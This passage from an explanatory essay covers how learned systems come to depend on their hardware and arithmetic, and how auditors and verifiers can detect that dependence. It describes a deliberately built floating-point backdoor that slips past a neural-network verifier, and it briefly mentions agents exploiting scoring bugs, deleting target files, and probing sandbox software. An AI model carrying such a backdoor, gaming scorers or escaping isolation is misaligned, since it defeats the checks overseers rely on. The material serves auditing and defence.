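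Batch-invariant programs remove the effect of batch size without using a more precise format. Their kernels add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. When attention combines 1,000 items, for example, a standard kernel may divide them into four sections of 250 under one load and into a different number under another. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the section size at 256, so the items are always divided into three sections of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical.

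Batch-invariant inference is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a standard server produced 1,000 short responses in 26 seconds, while the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case where adding one request that needed reproducible output forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut the server's throughput by 56%.

Later methods reduce the slowdown. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but stop the batch from influencing which ones the software picks. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the reproducible modes built into vLLM and SGLang. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* use padding so that the kernels always receive a batch of the same shape. One version of BlockLock ran 0.5–0.8% slower than ordinary batching in PyTorch, but it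 guarantees the same output only while the batch size stays fixed.

A batch-invariant mode is slower, which an auditor can usually accept. It also replaces some of the kernels, so turning it on changes the substrate, and a system that relied on the standard kernels might behave differently. The auditor should therefore compare the two modes before using the batch-invariant one as a baseline. In Xin and colleagues' test, the Qwen model scored 93.63% in SGLang's reproducible mode, close to its scores in the standard mode.

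The guarantee may also not cover every sampling setup. The same SGLang mode passed every test at temperature zero. But when the researchers used random sampling with fixed seeds, a response changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

### Change one property at a time

Thompson and Layzell rebuilt the tone circuit from separate chips. An auditor can test a neural network similarly by running the same weights on another GPU, in another number format or with another library. For agents in a simulated world, an auditor can halve the simulator's time step. Real physics doesn't depend on the time step, but the benefit from a numerical error should change with it. In the earlier spring example, halving the step would cut the energy of the fast-bouncing weight after one second from about 51 times the correct value to about 7 times.

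An auditor can test separately for closely related batch effects, as Xin and colleagues did. In each of their 26 comparisons, a model processed the same request twice, and the researchers checked whether the probabilities of the first 16 output tokens matched exactly. Two comparisons repeated the same batch, 14 changed the other requests, four moved the request within the batch, and six changed how much of the prompt came from stored results. With SGLang's standard settings, the Llama model failed nine comparisons and the Qwen model failed five, while the researchers' batch-invariant system passed all 26.

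Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) applies the method to an agent's memory and processor limits. The experimenters ran a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings, keeping the model, tasks and agent software the same. The strictest setting stopped the agent's software environment as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

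Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% between those two settings, but the intermediate settings suggest that fewer crashes don't fully explain the agent's higher success rate. Tripling the strict limit cut errors to 2.1% with no detectable change in success (p = 0.40), because most of the crashing attempts would have failed anyway. Above that point, errors fell only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because agents could now use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. The benchmark's developers used this method to choose resource limits for Terminal-Bench 4.0 that don't affect the scores.

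An auditor should also check whether a system's score depends on bugs in the scoring program. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and released a corrected version. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, while the ranking hardly changed. These results don't isolate the effect of scoring, because benchmark defects can also occur in the instructions and environments. But an agent that had been exploiting a scoring bug would probably score lower once the bug was fixed, even as other agents' scores rose.

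Testing properties one at a time will miss a dependence that appears only when two of them change together. Ten properties with two settings each allow ten single changes but 1,024 combinations. Yuan and colleagues had only twelve combinations, so they could test them all. When there are too many to test, an auditor can test single changes and then the pairs most likely to interact, such as batch size and number format.

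### A worked audit

Suppose an agent completes 82% of 500 tasks on its original system and 61% on a substitute. The weights, prompts and tasks are the same, and repeats on each system stay within 2 points of one another. The standard error of the difference is

√[(0.82 × 0.18 + 0.61 × 0.39) / 500] ≈ 0.028

or about 2.8 percentage points. The drop of 21 points is 7.6 times as large, and a 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 16 to 26 points.

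The standard error estimates how much the drop might vary with another 500 tasks of the same kind, and the noise floor estimates how much it might vary in another run of the same tasks. The 21-point drop is far too large for either to explain, so the agent's behaviour depends on something that differs between the two systems.

Because the agent attempted the same tasks both times, the auditor can also compare the results task by task. The agent completed 410 tasks on the original and 305 on the substitute. Suppose it completed 120 tasks only on the original and 15 only on the substitute. If changing the system made no systematic difference, each of these 135 tasks would be equally likely to fall in either group, and we'd expect 67 or 68 in the first, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 120 is about nine standard deviations higher. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, which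 Xin and colleagues used to compare the accuracy of two reproducible systems, finding no significant difference.

Comparing individual tasks is more useful when the drop is small. If the agent had scored 82% and 80%, the standard error would have been about 2.5 points, and an auditor couldn't have ruled out a dependence of several points in either direction from the totals alone. Gains and losses can also cancel out in the totals, as the 33 changed answers mostly did in Xin and colleagues' load test.

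So far, the audit shows only that a dependence exists. The substitute might differ from the original in several ways, or it might be faulty. The auditor should run other models on it, preferably ones trained on different equipment. If those models also lose about 20 points, the most likely explanation is a fault in the substitute.

### Find the cause by intervention

Suppose the other models do equally well on both systems, and the substitute differs from the original in its GPU, its library version and its number format. The auditor can now swap these back and forth:

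| GPU | Library | Number format | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | Original | 82% |
| Substitute | Substitute | Substitute | 61% |
| Original | Original | Substitute | 62% |
| Substitute | Substitute | Original | 81% |

In this invented example, changing only the format causes nearly all of the loss, and restoring only the format reverses it. The second result is useful because a change can be enough to cause a failure without being its only cause.

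The auditor can then narrow the search inside the network, much as Thompson clamped cells on the chip. The auditor can restore the original number format in half the layers and check whether the score recovers. If one layer out of 32 is responsible, repeatedly halving the candidates finds it in five rounds. If many layers each contribute a little, neither half will restore the score alone, and the auditor has to test larger groups. The auditor can also run the same text on both systems and copy one layer's internal values from the original run into the substitute run. If the right answer returns, a difference that matters must have entered at or before that layer.

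Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an investigation of this kind. In August 2025, engineers corrected an arithmetic mismatch in the software that chooses Claude's next token and removed an older workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a fast operation for finding the most likely tokens. On Google's TPU chips, that operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which suggested that the fault was in the version compiled for TPUs. Anthropic replaced the operation with an exact one.

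This was an ordinary fault, and nothing suggests that Claude had learned to exploit it. It would also have been hard to find by examining Claude's weights, because the cause was in the software that used its output.

### Exploitation or fragility?

The agent in the worked audit may depend on the number format because its training exploited some detail of rounding, or it may be so fragile that any small disturbance would have done the same damage. To find out which, the auditor can compare the performance lost when the format changes with the performance lost under random disturbances of equal size.

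First, the auditor gives both systems the same text, so that their responses can't diverge, and records how much the change of format alters the internal values. The auditor then tests the original system repeatedly, each time adding random changes of the same typical size in the same places. Suppose each of 100 sets of random changes lowers the agent's score by 0 to 4 points, while the change of format lowers it by 21. If the change of format were equivalent to another set of random changes, it would have about a 1% chance of lowering the score more than all 100 did. The 21-point loss would therefore be good evidence that the agent relies on something specific about the original format.

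Random changes of "equal size" should match the full distribution of sizes in the measured disturbance, not only the average. Two disturbances can have the same average size even if one is spread evenly and the other affects a few crucial tokens, as often happened when LongCat-Next's training collapsed. The auditor can match the distribution by shuffling the measured differences among positions.

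The comparison is also less informative if random changes lower the score by 20 points too. The agent is then fragile, but training might still have exploited something so delicate that any disturbance destroys it. OpenAI's linear network, which used values near the point where its software rounds to zero, could well fail under random changes for this reason.

Even a loss specific to the format doesn't prove exploitation, because the agent could have come to rely on the format by drift. Thompson and Layzell examined the tone circuit's ancestors, and an auditor can similarly test saved copies of a neural network from earlier in training. Exploitation is more likely if the score on the original system jumped when the gap between the two systems appeared. The auditor could also train one agent on each system and test both agents on both. If each agent does best on the system it was trained on,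 neither system is simply worse, and training has adapted each agent to its own system. This test is feasible for small circuits but very expensive for large language models.

### What an audit can miss

As the XOR circuit showed, an audit can't reveal a dependence on a property that never changes during the audit. Average scores can also hide a rare failure. Another of Anthropic's three bugs at first sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong kind of server. That would affect about four tasks in a 500-task audit, lowering the score by less than a percentage point even if all four failed. During the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of requests, so an audit's result could have depended on when it was run. Anthropic says its own evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

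Probing can change the behaviour too. Routing a signal out of Thompson's chip sometimes stopped the circuit from working, and the fault on Anthropic's TPUs varied with which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. It's therefore worth repeating the noise-floor measurement with the probes in place to see whether they change the results.

An outside auditor using a model over the internet often can't choose which hardware handles a request. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. Repeating a request doesn't necessarily sample all of them. In the routing bug, once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. An auditor's repeats could therefore agree closely and give a noise floor that is much too low.

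Anthropic's study of agent benchmarks recommends running tests at several times of day and on several days, which should average out some of this variation. It also notes that a developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do. Outside evaluators can compare results over time, but without the developer's help they often can't run a true substitution test, which requires changing one property while holding the rest of the system fixed.

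## How can an explanation be verified?

An explanation of a substrate dependence can make up to three claims: the behaviour depends on some property, that property acts through a particular mechanism, and the behaviour stays within some bound. These claims need different evidence, and an auditor can establish one without the others. By unplugging the oscilloscope, Layzell showed that his NOT gate depended on it, and a simulation with a resistor in its place confirmed the mechanism. Thompson and Layzell argued that the tone circuit was unlikely to misbehave in the long term because it reset regularly, although they didn't know the full mechanism.

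### Remove the property, then put it back

To test whether a behaviour depends on P, an auditor removes P, checks that the behaviour changes, then restores P and checks that the behaviour returns. Restoring P matters because removing something often disturbs other things as well. For instance, some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron. The cause was apparently the jolt to the power supply, since the oscillators could run without the iron.

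One cycle of removing and restoring P may also coincide with a change that would have happened anyway, so it's safer to run several trials, removing and restoring P in a random order. If an unstable circuit works half the time whatever the auditor does, the chance that it works whenever P is present and fails whenever P is absent over eight trials is 1 in 256.

Even a perfect result doesn't show how P acts. For example, unplugging an oscilloscope removes its resistance, capacitance and connection to earth all at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

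### Test the mechanism on something new

A proposed mechanism normally fits the observations that suggested it, so the auditor needs to use it to predict something else. Suppose leakage current drives the slow change in stored charge that Thompson and Layzell suspected in the tone circuit. If the leakage doubles with every 10 °C, the frequencies at which the circuit changes its answer should double too.

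At 31.2 °C, the circuit gave a steady high output from 4.5 kHz upwards. At 43.0 °C, that limit should be 4.5 × 2^1.18, or about 10.2 kHz. The actual limit was apparently slightly above the 10.4 kHz test tone, since the output for that tone was wrong a small fraction of the time. The rule also holds when the chip is colder. The output was steadily low up to 1.6 kHz at 31.2 °C, so at 23.5 °C this limit should fall to 1.6 × 2^−0.77, or about 0.94 kHz. That is just below the other test tone, 1.04 kHz, for which the output was occasionally wrong.

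This is encouraging, but Thompson made these measurements before anyone proposed the mechanism. A better test would use a temperature that nobody has tried. At 37 °C, for example, the rule predicts a steady high output from about 6.7 kHz. A rival explanation based on ordinary gate delays predicts a shift the other way, so the test would help distinguish the two. Even if the prediction held, it wouldn't show where in the chip the charge was, and any other effect that doubled every 10 °C would fit equally well.

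The auditor can also rebuild the effect in a model that contains M and as little else as possible. If the model reproduces the behaviour, M is enough to produce it, although the real system might produce it differently. The result is more convincing if the model has few adjustable values, because someone could tune a complicated model to reproduce almost anything. Interchange interventions similarly test a proposed mechanism in a neural network, but only among the variables the researcher has included.

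### What a failed simulation leaves open

In Thompson and Layzell's simulation, the circuit never distinguished the two tones, and Layzell's transistor oscillator didn't oscillate in simulation. Both simulations must have left something out or got something wrong, but their failure doesn't show what. A simulation relies on many assumptions at once, including those about delays, stray capacitances, the properties of each transistor and the numerical method, and any of them could have caused the failure.

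Suppose a simulation includes the right mechanism and also uses 20 estimated values, each with an independent 95% chance of being accurate enough. The chance that all 20 are is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the simulation would fail nearly two-thirds of the time even though the mechanism was correct.

An auditor can first simulate an ordinary circuit on the same chip. If that works, the simulation method is probably sound, and a failure to reproduce the learned circuit's behavior more likely means that the simulation omits a physical effect. The auditor can then add suspected effects one at a time. If adding a small capacitor at one point makes the simulated circuit work, that point is a good place to look on the real chip, but the auditor still has to find the capacitance there.

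### Bounds that don't need a mechanism

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know that a system's failure rate is below a certain limit, and one way to check is to test the system repeatedly. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

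That limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and it is an average. It offers little protection if someone can search for a rare input that causes a failure. A proof can cover every input in a range, provided its assumptions are true of the real machine.

### What a robustness verifier proves

The most developed proofs of this kind for neural networks concern robustness. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier give a different answer. A robustness verifier tries to prove that no such change exists within a chosen distance ε of a particular image x. If the network puts x in class i, the verifier has to show that, for every image x′ within that distance and every other class j,

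N(x′)ᵢ − N(x′)ⱼ > 0

N(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for class i, and the margin is the difference between the two scores. In a common test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, every pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking every possible image is infeasible, because even two options for each of the 784 pixels would give about 10²³⁶ images.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presents MIPVerify, a "complete" verifier, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves that an image is robust or finds an altered version that the network classifies differently. MIPVerify works on networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once you know which ReLUs are passing their input on, the network is linear. The verifier can therefore express the robustness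 question as linear constraints with some yes-or-no choices, which a standard solver can handle. Incomplete verifiers use approximations that are usually faster but leave some cases undecided.

A robustness proof is a bound in the sense used above. It doesn't explain how the network recognises a digit or show that its answer is right.

These proofs usually treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds, and so do most verifiers. Rounding in the verifier can lead it to "prove" something false about the exact network. Even a correct proof about the exact network may not apply to the deployed one, because rounding can change its behaviour. For example, if the smallest margin in the range is 0.0000001 and rounding can move it by 0.0000003, the deployed network may give a different answer from the one in the proof.

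### One verifier and five implementations

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained one image classifier on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify. They then ran each network with five versions of convolution available in PyTorch. Convolution slides filters across an image, and all five versions would give the same results in exact arithmetic.

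First, they changed one pixel by up to a millionth and watched the output. Because the ReLUs stayed in the same states, the output would have changed linearly if it had been computed exactly. Instead, it fluctuated irregularly, and differently in each implementation. A tiny change to the input could therefore change the rounding error almost as if it had been redrawn at random.

They used this to look for false proofs. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove that it was robust. Next, they used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer, and made tiny random adjustments to the result. They tried this with 32 images from each collection:

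| Implementation of convolution | False proofs, MNIST (of 32) | False proofs, CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

They found false proofs in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of them. In 18 cases, the implementation misclassified the verifier's image before they made any random adjustments to it.

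We can't use the 82 cases to estimate how often an ordinary robustness proof is wrong, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. An incomplete verifier called CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust, but none of the darkened ones, because its approximations left a safety margin that happened to be larger than the rounding error. The margin didn't prevent false proofs when Jia and Rinard designed a network specifically to mislead CROWN. CROWN simplified the network by merging some of its steps, which changed the rounding, and they found false proofs for all five implementations.

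*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes violations that are harder to dismiss because they involve unaltered test images. In each case, the network misclassified an image within the distance the certificate was supposed to cover.

### A backdoor that the verifier missed

Someone who designs the network can make the gap much larger. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built small networks in which large numbers should cancel and leave a small signal. Whether the signal survives depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers, as in the earlier example with 100,000,000. The networks kept the signal when they ran normally, but the solvers behind MIPVerify lost it in their calculations and so treated the output as constant. MIPVerify missed the networks' real behaviour in all 8,500 combinations of settings that the researchers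 tried, with three different solvers.

They then used one of these networks as a hidden switch in an ordinary MNIST classifier. When a faint mark in the corner of the image turned the switch on, the classifier added one to every digit it predicted, so a 3 became a 4. The corner was blank in all the normal images, so accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The mark was well within the range of changes that the verifier was supposed to consider.

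MIPVerify reported that an allowed change could cause an error for 4.38% of the test images, the same percentage as for the original classifier, but the correct figure was 100%. The mistake came from the order of the operations, not from a lack of digits, since the network and the solvers both used 64-bit numbers.

That order can depend on the hardware, the library and the batch size. Someone could therefore design a network that behaved well on an auditor's machine and misbehaved on another. Neither testing on the auditor's machine nor a correct proof about the exact network would reveal the misbehavior.

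Zombori and colleagues suggest a simple defence against their own attack: change every weight by a tiny random amount before verification. This has little effect on normal networks. Changing the original classifier's weights by up to one part in a billion left its accuracy and verified error rate the same. The hidden switch, however, relied on large numbers cancelling exactly. In about half of cases, the change disabled it permanently. In the other half it still worked but no longer relied on the rounding error, so the verifier could find it. With changes of up to one part in a billion, verification exposed the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images.

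An auditor could repeat this with several sets of random changes. With seven sets, the chance that the switch is off in all of them is 1 in 128. Alternatively, the auditor could approve only the changed network, which is safe from this particular backdoor if the switch is off. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible and don't claim that the defence would stop them.

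These networks differ from Thompson's circuit because people designed them to depend on rounding. They show that a proof can miss such a dependence, but not that ordinary training tends to produce one.

### When the verifier's own arithmetic is exact

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a more careful verifier, an existing certifier that had itself been formally verified. It calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic doesn't round. It works out a limit L on how much the margin can change per unit of distance, rather than finding the worst image in the range, and certifies x if the margin there is greater than L × ε. This usually overstates how far the margin could fall, and Murray wanted to know whether the overstatement was enough to cover rounding in the network.

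Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three networks, though the distances involved were only between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit numbers the distances rose to between about 0.0004 and 0.009, and with 64-bit numbers they fell below 10⁻¹⁴.

Murray then checked whether this mattered for ordinary images at commonly used distances, between 0.141 and 0.3. A search limited to images that a standard 8-bit file could store found no false certificates for the three naturally trained networks. Most test images passed the certifier's check by a wide margin, and the rounding errors were tiny. But the search could not rule out every counterexample, and the certifier had no measure of the rounding errors' size.

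In the last experiment, Murray altered the networks so that they added a large constant at one step and removed its effect at the next. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but on a real machine the large values produce large rounding errors, which remain after the constant has gone. The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found that 24 of those certificates were false. He found 204 false certificates (2.5% of the certified images) for the altered Fashion-MNIST network, which classifies pictures of clothing, and 370 (7.9%) for the altered CIFAR-10 network. These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed some.

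I think the contrast between the natural and altered networks is the most useful result here.

The certifier treated the two groups almost identically, although rounding errors were negligible in one and large enough to change answers in the other. An auditor who relies on exact-arithmetic certificates therefore has to check the size of the rounding errors separately.

### Putting the rounding into the proof

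Some verifiers do this as part of the proof. Murray's own method keeps the exact network's limit L and adds an allowance for rounding. It certifies an image only if

computed margin at x − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ bounds how far rounding could have moved the margin at x, and E₂ does the same for every other image in the range. Both are needed because L applies only to the exact network. The argument goes from the computed margin at x to the exact one, then to the exact margin at x′, and finally to the margin the machine would compute there.

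Suppose the computed margin is 5, L is 10 and ε is 0.3. Changing the image could reduce the margin by 3, which leaves 2. If E₁ and E₂ are each 0.01, the image passes with 1.98 to spare. If large intermediate values raise them to 1.2 each, the image fails. Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate that the earlier searches had found.

The method calculates the allowances layer by layer. If D is the largest possible rounding error in the values entering a layer, the largest possible error in the values leaving it is

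αD + β

where α is the most that the layer can amplify an existing error and β is the most that its own rounding can add. These limits can grow quickly. If every layer doubles the error and adds 0.000001, the limit is 0.000007 after three layers but more than 1 after 20. Real errors partly cancel, so the limit may be far larger than anything that happens in practice.

Murray reduces this problem by combining proof with measurement. Before deployment, an auditor can run the same input through the network in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and measure the difference. Adding the tiny proven limit on the 64-bit error to this difference gives a much tighter limit on the 32-bit error for that input.

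The rounding limits hold for any order of addition in an ordinary sum of products. This matters because ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways that might round differently. A verifier could instead model one fixed order exactly, and a batch-invariant program would help keep the real calculation in that order. But Zombori and colleagues point out that the proof would then hold only for that implementation.

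Jia and Rinard describe a way to eliminate the differences by restricting the network to evenly spaced values. If every input to a layer is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact result must be a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the computer's error is less than half that spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. With a spacing of 0.01, for example, a computed value of 3.7204 becomes 3.72 on every machine. However, the developer has to train and deploy a restricted network, and researchers had studied robust training for such networks much less than for ordinary ones.

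### What these proofs cost and assume

Allowing for rounding means certifying fewer images. Murray reports that the loss was small for every network tested except the CIFAR-10 one, where the 64-bit measurements recovered most of it. Each check took milliseconds on an ordinary processor. GPUPoly, part of the older verification package ERAN that also allows for rounding, could certify almost no images for four of the five image networks in its standard 32-bit form.

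Lower precision is a bigger obstacle. Murray's limits become useless when the number of terms in a sum times the largest relative error from one rounding reaches about 1. That happens at 2,048 terms in FP16 and 256 in BF16, and sums in language models often have thousands of terms. GPUs commonly add 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which would help, but a proof would have to model this.

The method also covers only networks whose nonlinear functions act on one number at a time and involve no rounding. ReLU qualifies, but smooth functions such as the sigmoid don't, and neither does the softmax in a transformer's attention layers. Rounding can change a smooth function's basic properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

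Murray's main proof also assumes that the computer rounds each operation to the nearest available number and keeps denormal numbers. The second assumption does not hold for OpenAI's linear network, which relied on TensorFlow replacing denormal numbers with zero. Murray extends the theory to systems that do this, but hasn't checked the extension with Rocq, the proof-checking software used for the rest. The program that issues the certificates is separate from the checked proof, and nobody has formally verified it.

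Software libraries can also break a proof's assumptions. Jia and Rinard warn that a proof for ordinary sums of products may not hold if the library switches to the Winograd method, which arranges the calculation differently. They recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover. An auditor could then check that the deployed software uses one of those implementations, and check again after every update.

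Someone using a remote server may not know what software it runs. *TAO* (2025) proposes accepting the server's result if the error in each operation is within a tolerance, rather than requiring identical bits. The tolerance is based on proven rounding limits and on errors measured in practice. The method can trace a disagreement to a single operation, and it could catch a server that runs the wrong calculation. But a difference within the tolerance can still reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, so passing the check doesn't show that the model would write the same text on another machine.

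An allowance for rounding error does not cover hardware or software that gives the wrong answer. A proof that assumed correct arithmetic would not have helped find the faulty operation on Anthropic's TPUs.

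## Can the dependence be prevented, and at what cost?

Engineers can often prevent a dependence they anticipate by blocking the optimiser's access to the property, or by varying the property during training so that relying on it gives no advantage. But restrictions may rule out good solutions, and varying some properties doesn't prevent dependence on others that stay the same in every test. Some engineers would rather keep the dependence because it can allow smaller circuits and cheaper parts, even if the result is harder to analyse or impossible to copy.

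### Putting the property out of reach

Banning feedback loops is one simple way to restrict an evolving circuit. Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware* describes how researchers at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory did this when they evolved logic circuits for a chip that would wear out after roughly 10,000 reprogrammings. To spare the chip, they tested candidates in a simulator, but a circuit with loops might have relied on the simulated timing of the gates and then failed in hardware. Without loops, the speed of the gates affects when the answer is ready but not what it is.

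Forbidding feedback loops protects against timing differences that nobody has measured, but it also rules out any circuit that needs memory. If the 100 cells available to Thompson's tone circuit had worked as ordinary logic gates with no loops, a signal would have passed through all of them in at most 500 nanoseconds, so the output couldn't have depended on any input older than that. The shorter of the two pulses the circuit had to tell apart lasts 100 times as long. Allowing loops controlled by a clock makes the task easy again, but the designer then has to supply the clock.

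For programs and AI agents, developers can run the scoring program on a separate machine that accepts an answer and returns only a score. This would have stopped GenProg's candidate from deleting the file of target outputs. But isolation doesn't correct a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing, and the isolation software may have flaws that an agent can look for, as the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face apparently did. A narrower restriction is to fix how the arithmetic is done. For example, a batch-invariant program stops the batch size from affecting a language model's output, but it runs more slowly.

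Restrictions can also make the search less effective. The Japanese laboratory proposed evolving circuits from larger building blocks, which leaves fewer combinations to search. According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson objected that coarser blocks can make the score change more abruptly from one design to the next. In the extreme case, evolution would do no better than random guessing.

*Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, 2020) tested how some restrictions affected evolution's success. The researchers evolved circuits to steer a small wheeled robot around obstacles, using a chip from Heidelberg University with a 16 × 16 array of configurable transistors. All ten runs with the full chip succeeded. When the researchers bypassed the transistors, leaving evolution only the wiring to change, all ten runs failed, even after 12,000 generations. Runs with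 an array of simulated units whose output depended only on their present inputs also failed every time. When the simulated units had an internal state that changed gradually over time, five runs out of ten succeeded.

A small simulated neural network also had units of this kind, in a layout chosen to suit the task. It succeeded in all ten runs, taking 1,806 generations on average, compared with 617 for the chip. So the controller needed some dynamics of its own, but they didn't have to come from transistors, and a simulated network can run on any computer. The difference in generations is only just significant (p = 0.049). The two set-ups also encoded and mutated their designs differently, so the hardware may not explain the whole difference.

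### Testing every candidate on several chips

In 1996 Thompson proposed leaving the search unconstrained and testing each candidate on about ten chips, taken from separate manufacturing batches so that they differed as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold the chips at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would cover the permitted range. Because the chips could run in parallel, testing would take no longer than with one chip.

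The main advantage of this plan is that it can discourage a dependence nobody understands. Thompson and Layzell suspected stray capacitance in the tone circuit but never located it. If that capacitance differs from chip to chip, testing on ten chips varies it anyway.

How much this discourages a dependence also depends on the scoring formula. Suppose a mutation makes a circuit use a quirk of one chip, which raises its score there by g points and lowers it by c points on each of the other n − 1 chips. Its average score then changes by

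[g − (n − 1)c] / n

If a mutation exploits a quirk of one chip, it might gain 10 points on that chip and lose 2 on every other. A search that uses only that chip would reward the mutation, but over ten chips it lowers the average score by 0.8 points. If the mutation does no harm on the other chips, it raises the average by 1 point, so selection still favours it. Scoring each circuit by its lowest result on any chip would remove that reward, unless the circuit scored lowest on the chip with the quirk.

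Thompson built a version of this set-up, which Whitley and colleagues say he called the "Evolvatron". Gordon and Bentley report that he took an evolved population of tone circuits and let it evolve further on five FPGAs, held at the limits of a set range of conditions. The range covered temperature, voltage, manufacture, packaging, electronic surroundings, output load and the circuit's position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. Thompson and Layzell continued this work in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), and Garvie and colleagues, including Thompson, later wrote that the approach "met with some success". These results are encouraging but fall well short of showing that a circuit would work on any chip of the same model.

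### Two halves of one chip

Garvie and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, although they had only one Heidelberg chip. In the first ten runs, they evolved obstacle-avoiding controllers on the chip's top half alone. Within 300 generations, a typical controller could drive the robot in laps around the arena. All ten controllers failed when the researchers moved them to the bottom half, where the typical one made the robot spin in place.

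The researchers then evolved controllers that ran in the top or bottom half at random on each trial. A controller that worked equally well in both halves appeared after 500 generations, and all ten runs eventually produced one. The extra variation almost certainly made the difference, since there were no exceptions in either set of runs.

However, the controllers succeeded only in places where they had evolved. The researchers think the method would probably work between chips as well, but a controller could rely on something that both halves share and another chip lacks. To find out, they would need to evolve controllers on several chips and test them on others not used in the search.

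The same project shows why it can help to vary what happens between tests. In early attempts to evolve circuits that recognised spoken words, some circuits scored better after repeated testing, most likely because charge built up in stray capacitance on the chip. These circuits spread through the population until a new candidate discharged the capacitance, and scores across the population suddenly fell. The researchers began loading random configurations onto the chip between tests, so a circuit could no longer benefit reliably from charge left by earlier ones. Every solution found after that kept its score during long tests.

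### Noise in simulators and games

The Heidelberg chip was real, but it controlled a simulated robot during evolution. Garvie and colleagues wrote the simulator in a style that the Sussex roboticist Nick Jakobi helped develop in the 1990s. Jakobi later proposed "minimal simulations", which model only the few features of the world that a task requires and vary the rest at random from trial to trial. A controller that relies on one of the varied details does badly in many of the trials, so the programmer doesn't need to model those details accurately.

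Garvie and colleagues measured the real robot's motors and sensors repeatedly and added about as much noise to the simulation as they had observed. A controller evolved to find a target in an empty arena achieved 96.3% of its simulated score on the real robot. Another, evolved for an arena full of obstacles, achieved 93.1%.

Yet this noise didn't stop controllers from relying on the chip. The ten that failed in the bottom half had also evolved with a noisy simulated robot, but always in the same piece of silicon. Noise can also create a new dependence. A simulated robot might get out of corners only because random jitter in its motors shakes it free, so a real robot with smoother motors would stay stuck.

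A similar problem arises in the Arcade Learning Environment, which tests AI agents on dozens of Atari games. Each game starts in the same state, and the same actions always produce the same result, so an agent can get a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions without responding to the screen. To prevent this, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommends "sticky actions", a setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

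Suppose the emulator has a 25% chance of delaying each change of action. A memorised sequence with 20 changes would have a 0.75²⁰ chance of playing out exactly as planned, or about 1 in 315. An agent that responds to the screen can often recover from a late move.

The emulator's determinism matches the original Atari console, which had no source of randomness. A memorised sequence of actions would be a good solution if the aim were only to score highly on that console. Machado and colleagues object to it because they want to know whether an agent can make good decisions in a variety of situations.

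### What every copy shares

Variation removes reliance only on what varies. Suppose v stands for the substrate properties that change during training, and c for those that always have the value c₀. The search then scores a design D by

the average of F(D, v, c₀) over the values of v used in training

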